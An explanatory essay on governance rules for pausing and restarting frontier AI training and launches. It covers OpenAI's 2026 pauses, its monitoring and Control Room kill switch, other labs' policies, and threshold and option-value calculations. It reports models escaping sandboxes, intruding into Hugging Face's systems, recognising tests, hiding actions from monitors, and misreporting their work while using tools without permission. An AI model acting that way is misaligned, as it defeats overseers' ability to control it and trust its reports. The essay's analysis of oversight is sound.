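# Should stopping be easier than proceeding in high-stakes AI decisions?

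## What does it mean to make stopping easier than proceeding?

Companies that build the most capable AI models must decide whether to begin training each model, continue when something odd turns up, let their own employees use it, and release it to the public. Under one proposal to make stopping easier than proceeding, any one person who sees a danger could pause the training or launch without asking permission, and work would resume only when a wider group agreed. Some industries already give workers a similar power. At Toyota, for example, anyone on an assembly line can pull a cord to report a problem and, if necessary, stop the line. Critics reply that pauses are expensive, that people will call many of them by mistake, and that rival companies may not pause.

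The question became practical in 2026. That July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction) got around the barriers of a security test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT (CIOL, *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*). They then accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI post stressing that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". That leaves open which people decide and how many of them have to agree.

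### From training run to release

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. Training sets the weights, and a frontier training run trains a model at or near the limit of current capability. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide.

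Training has two main parts. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the raw model useful by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs they want and penalises it for the rest.

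During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that point. They can pause a run and later resume it from the last checkpoint, but they lose the work done since then and the time the chips stand idle. A checkpoint is also a working model that somebody could steal. OpenAI lists checkpoint encryption among its security measures for GPT-6 Astra, the model it was preparing for release in September 2026.

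Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Some tests measure usefulness, and others look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without help. Test results are an unreliable basis for deciding either to proceed or to stop, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

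A company usually uses an AI model internally first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this stage, "internal deployment" covers use by employees and by other AI systems, as well as applying the model to especially valuable work such as automating AI research. The company may then open the model to the public through a website or a programming interface while keeping the weights on servers it controls. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download.

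Someone can say stop at many points along this path:

- Before a run begins. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while smaller ones gave it more evidence about the model's behaviour. It restarted the run on 28 August, after it had put new security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- During a run, by halting the chips and keeping the latest checkpoint.
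- Before internal use. With Astra, OpenAI made this a formal gate: an evaluation of whether the model behaves as intended, with the power to block its use by employees.
- During internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company cut off access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI later restored limited access.
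- Before public release, or afterwards for as long as the company runs the servers. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on how simple a local shutdown is: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks the same feat close to impossible on a global scale.
- Before publication of the weights. This is the last stop that can fully work, since nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

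The ability to stop is separate from the right to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. As CIOL points out, the 35 seconds begin only once a researcher or an automatic monitor has given the order. Deciding who may give that order is harder. A stop right lets a person or body pause a run or a launch without first getting others to agree. A restart rule determines who must agree, and on what evidence, before the paused work resumes.

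### How sure, and how many

Any arrangement that makes stopping easier than proceeding involves two thresholds. The evidence threshold is how probable the danger must be before stopping, or proceeding, is the right choice. The voting threshold is how many people must agree before the work stops or resumes. These are separate choices, though people often discuss them as a single scale from cautious to bold. A hypothetical case shows why that is a mistake.

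Suppose an engineer on night duty notices at two in the morning that a model in training has sent messages to an address outside its sealed environment. The cause may be a harmless logging fault, or the model may have found a way out. She puts the chance that it found a way out at 30%, and the team lead, whom she wakes, puts it at 10%. The five members of the company's launch committee meet at nine, read the logs, and arrive at 20%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 2%. The run stops once *k* of these seven people put the chance of danger at *t* or higher, where *t* is the evidence threshold and *k* is the voting threshold.

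If the company lets anyone stop the run, but only when danger is more likely than not (*t* = 50%, *k* = 1), the engineer needs nobody's permission. She still has no grounds to act, because nobody's estimate comes near 50%, so the run continues. If a slight suspicion is enough but four people must share it (*t* = 5%, *k* = 4), the run stops, because six of the seven do. However, it stops at nine, seven hours after the engineer saw the messages, because she and the team lead are only two of the four votes needed. So a company that lets any employee stop the work may see hardly any stops if it sets the threshold high. With a low threshold, a company that requires a majority may see many stops, but they may all come late.

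The voting threshold matters just as much as the evidence threshold. If *t* stays at 20% and one vote is enough, the engineer alone can halt the run at two in the morning. If stopping takes four votes, the run never stops, because only she and one committee member reach 20%.

Resuming also depends on how many people must agree and how low they must put the danger. If a bare majority of the five-person committee can restart the run once they put the danger below 10%, it resumes that same morning, because three members already put it that low. If all five must put it below 1%, the run waits until somebody finds out what the messages were. A full arrangement therefore needs four settings, two for stopping and two for resuming. The rule "one person may pause, many must agree to resume" sets only the number of votes. A company could adopt it and still demand strong evidence from the person who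 pauses, or accept weak evidence of safety from the group that resumes.

Published policies often cover evidence in more detail than voting. Most are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer states which model capabilities require which safeguards, or a halt. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that when its monitoring raises a top-priority alert, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a low evidence threshold for stopping, since doubt favours a pause, but it does not settle what happens if the teams disagree. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, has developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only once certain safety thresholds are met.

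Requiring a safety case makes proceeding harder, because whoever wants to do the work must first argue in writing, with evidence, that the specific activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

In *Principles for the AGI race*, Saunders argues that decisions that put the whole world at risk should involve more people, ideally including some outside the country making the decision. He accepts that at some point, lack of time or the danger of informing an enemy outweighs the benefit of consulting more people. Both problems are more serious for an emergency stop than for a restart, which can usually wait.

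Evidence and votes get confused because agreement is a kind of evidence. If four engineers read the logs separately and all of them worry, danger is more likely than if only one does. Their agreement is weaker evidence if all four heard the same alarming account from the same colleague. And if no one else agrees at two in the morning, that may be only because the others are asleep.

### Two ways to be wrong

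A false stop happens when someone stops the work but there was no danger. If the engineer halts the run and the messages turn out to come from a logging fault, she has made a false stop, even if her decision was sensible given what she knew. A missed danger is a real danger for which nobody stopped the work. Lowering either threshold for stopping tends to cause more false stops and fewer missed dangers, and raising it does the opposite. Only better information reliably reduces both.

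Bengio and colleagues describe a similar bind for governments, the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Inside a company, the time to decide can shrink from years to minutes. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide when to use a kill switch, possibly before they have all the information.

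False stops are also harder to count than missed dangers. A missed danger may come to light when it causes harm, but a false stop can go unrecognised for good, because the pause prevents the events that would have shown whether the danger was real. Companies have some experience of false alarms at a smaller scale. OpenAI warned users that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive work on computer security. But according to CIOL, it has not said how often Control Room has ended research jobs, or how many of those interventions followed false alerts. Outsiders therefore cannot work out a rate of false stops for training runs, and there is little data from AI companies to support claims that a stop right would produce many of them or hardly any.

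### The four possible rules

If we ignore evidence and consider only votes, there are four combinations. The last column matters most in practice, because the choice of voting rule affects the outcome when people disagree.

| To stop | To proceed | Everyday example | If people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Many agree | Any member of a climbing party can call a halt; the party climbs on when everyone is willing | The work stays stopped |
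| One person | One person | Any lifeguard can clear the pool, and any lifeguard can let the swimmers back in | Whoever acted last gets their way |
| Many agree | One person | A club secretary can book the annual trip alone; cancelling it takes a vote of the members | The work goes on |
| Many agree | Many agree | A town council votes to begin roadworks and must vote again to halt them | Whatever was happening continues |

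The proposal to make stopping easier follows the climbing party's rule. A company follows the club's rule if its chief executive can order a launch and only a majority of the board can prevent it. How much a right to stop achieves also depends on the rule for restarting. Under the lifeguards' rule, a worried employee can halt a run, but this may give her very little power because the team lead can restart it a minute later.

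"Proceeding" covers both starting something for the first time and resuming paused work. Before a company launches a model, a stop right amounts to a veto, because the launch cannot happen until the objector withdraws the objection or it is overridden under the restart rule. Once a run is under way, the same right interrupts work that is costing the company money by the hour.

### The main positions

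Supporters of the rule hold that a needless pause usually delays work by days, while an unchecked danger may do far more harm. They conclude that one person's worry should be enough to stop the work, but restarting it should take more than one person's confidence. A narrower version applies the rule only to irreversible steps, above all publishing model weights, and leaves other decisions to ordinary management.

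Opponents of the rule think that stopping is itself dangerous. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that during a pause, research on making AI systems behave as intended would stall while plausible but false speculation became accepted wisdom. This argument concerns a halt to all AI development, and it is much weaker against stopping a single run for one night. The other worry is about rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but a developer that slows down alone risks suffering commercially. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing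 cyber capabilities* (2026) notes.

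## Who can stop a training run or launch at AI companies today?

OpenAI has given the fullest public account of who can stop what, which it published after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A monitoring model, the staff on call and a few senior leaders can each halt or block a training run, and a board committee can delay a release. OpenAI has explained much less about who can restart the work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published conditions under which they would halt, but are less specific about who would give the order and how quickly.

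### Before a run starts at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Under the guidelines, a team should submit a safety case before starting a run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, the safety case should be reviewed by several senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of the reviewers should be able to veto the run.

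The guidelines also make the senior people in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. OpenAI hopes this will lead training teams to push safety work forward themselves. Without this rule, a research leader might get credit for a fast run while the head of safety took the blame for slowing it down.

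A preset limit can block development without a vote. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a rate that would block further progress. Frequent recognition undermines the test results in the safety case.

These are partly aspirations. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will struggle to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. By November, however, OpenAI required approved safety cases for agents' research jobs. Each job is linked to a safety case when it starts, so one case can presumably cover many jobs without the chief scientist having to read a new document for each experiment.

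### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI said in August that it monitors runs in progress with a series of automated checks. Small detectors read the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). When they detect something unusual, more powerful automated investigators review the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detection.

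A probable breach of a critical security boundary triggers a top-priority alert. Under the 30-minute rule, the safety, security and research teams are then to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that the alert is false. If everyone meets both time limits, the work stops within about an hour.

The word "conclusively" makes this a very cautious rule. In the hypothetical case of the engineer on night duty, the least worried member of the launch committee put the chance of an escape at 2%. That estimate doesn't conclusively rule out an escape, so under OpenAI's rule the run would stop. The rule also goes further than a stop right. Someone with a stop right may choose whether to pause a run, but OpenAI's teams have a duty to stop it unless they can conclusively rule out the danger.

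Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring mainly for internal use of its best models and for frontier reinforcement-learning runs. From 7 August it required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. By mid-August it also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The monitors need about a fifth of the computing power used to generate the output they watch.

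OpenAI then replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident to see whether the expanded system would have caught it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, the sealed environment they were supposed to stay in, and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. A team following the 30-minute rule would have had more than a day to spare. However, the replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be, because OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like when it expanded the system.

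### The run that kept going on 20 September

On 20 September 2026, a research model in training got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run nevertheless continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. If this was a top-priority alert, as the outside contact suggests, the teams should have paused the run about half an hour after the alert, some two hours earlier than they did.

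NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports OpenAI's explanation that the run did not stop automatically as the company had expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The people who could have stopped it by hand then hesitated. One plausible reading is that staff who expect dangerous runs to stop automatically will assume that a run still going must be safe. The published accounts contain no sign that anybody lacked permission to act, and someone did eventually stop the run manually.

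The guidelines OpenAI published nine days later would fix only part of this. They recommend that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. On 20 September someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes, so that safeguard would not have paused the run. A stricter version would pause the run after 30 minutes unless someone had explicitly cleared the alert. That would make the August rule automatic, so the run would pause if a confused or distracted reviewer failed to clear the alert.

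### Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November. The system deals with the technical half of the September failure. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as an experiment or a test. The job registers with Control Room, names its approved safety case and receives an identification number.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
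3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission, and the model produces output only if it does.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark the number as stopped. The engine then refuses every further request from that job.

The researcher's program may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. This matters because researchers write and often change those programs, and Raj reports that OpenAI considers them unsuitable for critical safety protections. Control Room does not depend on a run stopping itself, which the company had relied on in September when a run failed to stop.

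OpenAI's monitor is itself an AI model. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, it watches the training of every frontier model and can send the stop order to Control Room without waiting for a person. The 35-second limit starts as soon as the monitor sends the order. If the decision is left to people, a repeat of the September confusion could still delay the stop by hours.

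If Control Room itself goes down, through a fault or an attack, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. In September, by contrast, the run continued when the shutdown broke. The Insider reports that the refusal rule already applied to research on frontier models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days. The drawback is that a fault in one service could halt a lot of harmless research at once. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, because a stop order would not reach a job that never registered.

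### What OpenAI paused in 2026, and what let it restart

The year's pauses differ in what triggered them and in how much evidence OpenAI wanted before it resumed. In the earliest, OpenAI cut off internal access to the model built for long tasks. That pause was over by the time the company described it on 20 July. To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access on that basis and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

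One of the new safeguards is a monitor that reads the model's whole course of action during a session. If it suspects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the employee who is using the model. That employee alone can let the work continue if the monitor was mistaken. The employee knows the task best and can clear up a false alarm quickly, but is also the person who most wants the task finished. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

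The Hugging Face incident led to a much wider pause in July. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. The pause had covered all these jobs at once, but each one had to be shown safe before it restarted.

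A test result triggered the next pause, with no new incident. On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" abilities in cyberattack, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, required this. Under the framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the higher "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI paused the work because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", before establishing that it had, which is a low evidence threshold for stopping.

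The two-week pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, the company extended its monitoring and red-teamed its own research systems, attacking them to find weaknesses. Some work stayed on hold after the two weeks. The largest planned run did not restart until 28 August, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI first moved its safety research and its alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. This order avoids holding up the research that would make it safe to continue, which a general pause can do.

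The broadest pause followed the run of 20 September, when OpenAI suspended training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, after a red-teaming exercise in which groups of AI agents tried to break out of the company's research environments. Some agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown faults, according to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the faults, tightened its network security, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting training with the models cut off from the internet.

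The evidence for that restart was weaker than what OpenAI requires of its staff during an alert. Someone who wants to keep a suspect run going must show conclusively that the alert is false. For the restart of frontier training, the company reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves room for routes that take more effort. The comparison is not quite fair, since proving that a large computer system has no weaknesses is much harder than explaining a single alert, but OpenAI did not require anything close to certainty before resuming.

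There was also little outside confirmation. OpenAI explained the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Neither newspaper names a person or committee that approved the restart.

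OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the September incident. It planned a new run instead, with further work on the model's behaviour. A company can therefore restart training in general without ever resuming the model that caused the alarm.

### Who can stop a launch

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's models need a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before external release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, so the group cannot stop a launch that the leadership wants.

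At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch report by Tweakers on the change that made the committee independent. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. This is an important check because the committee does not answer to the executives who want to launch. But it comes late, when the company has already trained the model and may have been using it internally, and the power Tweakers describes covers only releases.

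The best-known launch OpenAI has stopped is that of GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal tests.

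OpenAI presented stopping the launch as a company decision, and accounts of it do not mention the board committee using its power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it on television as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The decision was separate from the September training pause, which OpenAI said did not involve this model. The company kept the underlying base model and hopes to use it for further reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave up one version less than a month after releasing the previous one, so the decision was fairly easy compared with halting all frontier training.

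OpenAI's arrangements look like this when set side by side:

| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reinforcement-learning run that has not begun (guideline) | Any one of the senior leaders who review the safety case | Before the run begins | It begins only if no reviewer vetoes it |
| Activity that sets off a top-priority alert | The safety, security and research teams on call | Within 30 minutes of the alert | The August post names nobody |
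| A research job registered with Control Room | A person or a monitoring model | Within 35 seconds of the order | The published descriptions name nobody |
| A session with a long-running model | The session monitor | While the session is running | The employee using the model |
| A public release | The company's leadership or the board committee | Before release | The leadership, unless the board committee is still holding the release back |

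The last column is the weakest, because OpenAI assigns only the least serious kind of restart to a particular person, when an employee overrules the session monitor.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the companies' published policies share. The common elements include a commitment to halt development if a model shows dangerous capabilities before the company has safeguards ready for them, and some form of internal and external oversight. The policies differ in how specifically they identify who would act on the commitment to halt.

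The 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, required a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the training and deployment decisions it covered. The officer and the chief executive together made the final judgement on whether a model was still safely short of a dangerous capability. The officer therefore had a veto over the covered decisions, which is a strong form of stop right, but only one person held it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause.

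Anthropic's conduct since then has been more cautious than that change might suggest. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Later in the year it also delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. If so, the decision differs from most of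 OpenAI's pauses, which came after something had gone wrong.

The other three companies each put the stop at a different point. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind committed to a general release of a model that has reached one of its listed danger levels only after a corporate governance body judges the model's safety case adequate. Meta's 2025 framework also covers development, and the company committed to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. In its 2025 policy, xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a running system if leaving it on would make a catastrophe materially more likely, so the policy permits a shutdown but does not require one.

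These documents cover conditions for halting, but they contain nothing as concrete as a team with a pager and 30 minutes to decide. This doesn't prove that the companies would react slowly, since they may have unpublished internal procedures, and OpenAI had also published little of this kind before July. But other companies need such procedures too. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their models escaped tests and attacked other computer systems.

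### Can any employee stop the work?

None of the policies described here gives every employee the right to order a stop. Control Room comes closest, because it accepts stop orders from people as well as monitors, and CIOL describes the person giving the order only as a researcher. If any researcher could stop any job, including a colleague's, OpenAI would have something close to the cord on Toyota's assembly line. The published descriptions explain how the system carries out a stop order, but not which employees may give one or which jobs they may stop.

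According to the New York Times investigation, two OpenAI employees without that power emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures. Other staff told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security.

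OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. But someone who uses those channels still needs a more senior person to agree before the work stops. The two employees had raised the right kind of problem months in advance with the people who could have acted on it, but the tests continued.

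## When do unequal costs justify stopping on weak evidence?

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face incident were worried about monitoring but had no proof that an attack was coming. A worry like theirs is a good reason to stop work if a pause would do little harm and the danger it might prevent is large, even if the chance of that danger is small. A short calculation shows how small the chance can be.

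### The evidence threshold

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the work is dangerous.
- *L* is the loss if the work is dangerous and nobody stops it.
- *D* is the cost of a pause, such as idle chips and a later launch.
- *r* is the share of the loss that a pause averts. It is usually less than 1, because the pause may come too late or the investigators may miss the problem.

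If the work continues, the expected loss is *pL*. If it pauses, the company pays *D* for certain and still faces an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, the part that the pause fails to avert. Pausing is therefore the better choice when

*D* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*.

Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves *D* < *prL*, and dividing by *rL* gives the evidence threshold for stopping:

*p* > *D*/(*rL*).

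Suppose a pause costs $50 million, the harm would be $10 billion and the pause would avert half of it. If the danger is real, the pause saves $5 billion. The cost is 1% of that, so the company should stop whenever it puts the chance of danger above 1%. These are round numbers for illustration, and the threshold moves a long way when they change:

| Cost of the pause (*D*) | Harm (*L*) | Share averted (*r*) | Stop if danger is above |
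|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 billion | 0.5 | 1% |
| $5 million | $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| $500 million | $10 billion | 0.5 | 10% |
| $50 million | $1 billion | 0.5 | 10% |
| $50 million | $100 billion | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| $50 million | $10 billion | 1 | 0.5% |
| $50 million | $10 billion | 0.05 | 10% |
| $50 million | $10 billion | 0.005 | 100% |

In the last row, even certain danger would not justify the pause, because the pause would do almost nothing to reduce it. People arguing over whether to stop tend to discuss how likely and how bad the danger is, but *r* matters just as much.

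A company that follows a 1% threshold will make many false stops. If it gets 100 alarms, each with a 2% chance of being real, stopping every time costs $5 billion. On average, two of the alarms are real and stopping for them averts $10 billion in losses, so the company saves a net $5 billion even though 98 of its stops were mistaken.

A low threshold also settles some disagreements. In the hypothetical case of the engineer on night duty, seven people's estimates of the danger ranged from 2% to 30%. At a threshold of 1%, all seven should want to stop the run, even though the highest estimate is 15 times the lowest.

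Weather forecasters and doctors use the same formula to decide when to act. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) recommends protecting against bad weather when its forecast probability is higher than the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection can prevent. In medicine, the threshold for treating a patient is the harm of the treatment divided by the product of the disease's harm and the proportion of it that treatment prevents. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease.

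For an AI company, the equivalent question is whose losses count. The company pays for the pause, but much of the harm from an escaped model would fall on other people. If only $1 billion of the $10 billion would fall on the company, and it ignores the rest, its threshold rises from 1% to 10%. At probabilities between 1% and 10%, the company would rather carry on, even though everyone else would be better off if it stopped.

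The formula also minimises only the average loss. Stephenson (2025), who studies early warnings of extreme hazards, calculates both the average total loss and how much it varies. A company that could survive a dozen $50 million pauses but not one $10 billion loss has reason to stop even when the chance of that loss is below 1%.

### What a pause can teach

The value of *r* depends largely on what people learn during the pause. If a company halts a run for a week, learns nothing new, and restarts it unchanged, it has only delayed any harm by a week.

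Economists worked out the value of waiting for information in the 1970s, starting with decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in papers of the same year, noticed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits this value when a choice cannot be undone. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner can preserve the forest now and still clear it later, but cannot get it back once it is cleared. If the owner may learn in the meantime how valuable the forest is, keeping it has an extra value, called the option value.

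Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice, since nobody can recall them. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous. Publishing a safe model is worth $100 million, or $90 million after a three-month delay, and publishing a dangerous one causes a loss of $1 billion. The company has three options, valued here in millions of dollars:

- Publish now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.
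- Wait three months for a test that is certain to reveal any danger, and publish only if the model is safe: 0.95 × 90 = 85.5.
- Wait three months, learn nothing and publish anyway: 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.5.

Publishing now is worth $45 million and never publishing is worth nothing, but waiting for the test is worth $85.5 million. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines the option value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had in mind as the value of waiting when one expects to learn, minus the value of waiting when one does not. Here it is 85.5 − 35.5, or $50 million. If the company learns nothing by waiting, the option value is zero and the delay loses $9.5 million. The delay is worthwhile even with an imperfect test, as long as the test catches about one dangerous model in five.

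Waiting to learn more can also cost too much. If a three-month delay cost $60 million instead of $10 million, waiting would be worth only $38 million even with a perfect test, so the company should publish now.

A company learns nothing from a pause when nobody investigates, or when the model can recognise every available test. Sometimes the information comes from the work itself, and stopping the work cuts it off. OpenAI avoided this in August 2026 by letting smaller runs continue while it held back its largest. A pause can also be useful without new knowledge if the company spends it improving its safeguards. According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on an online forum, delay is better only if one expects to decide with better information later, or if the action will have become more worthwhile by then.

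The same post treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and a pause is not fully reversible either. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. A company can restart its chips but cannot recover the weeks they stood idle. The argument for stopping therefore depends on the harm being much larger than the loss from pausing, as well as harder to undo.

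Opponents of a stop can also appeal to option value and ask to wait for more evidence before anyone interferes with the run. The OECD guide discusses this argument in relation to climate change. Some people want to postpone spending on emissions cuts until the science improves, but the planet keeps warming while they wait. Similarly, a model that may be attacking other computers could continue while the committee gathers evidence. If a pause does little harm and the attack would be hard to undo, pausing keeps the choice open.

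The practical importance of option value is uncertain, and the OECD guide found few attempts to measure it. One of them, a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that option value mattered considerably less than accurate ordinary estimates of the forest's value. This suggests that a company deciding whether to stop should put most of its effort into estimating the harm and the cost realistically.

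### One threshold or two?

The calculation so far gives one threshold for both stopping and restarting. If a probability of danger above 1% is reason to stop a run, a probability below 1% is reason to continue or restart it. If an investigation lowers the estimate from 2% to 0.9%, the run should therefore restart immediately. Stopping on weak evidence of danger but restarting only on strong evidence of safety needs a further argument.

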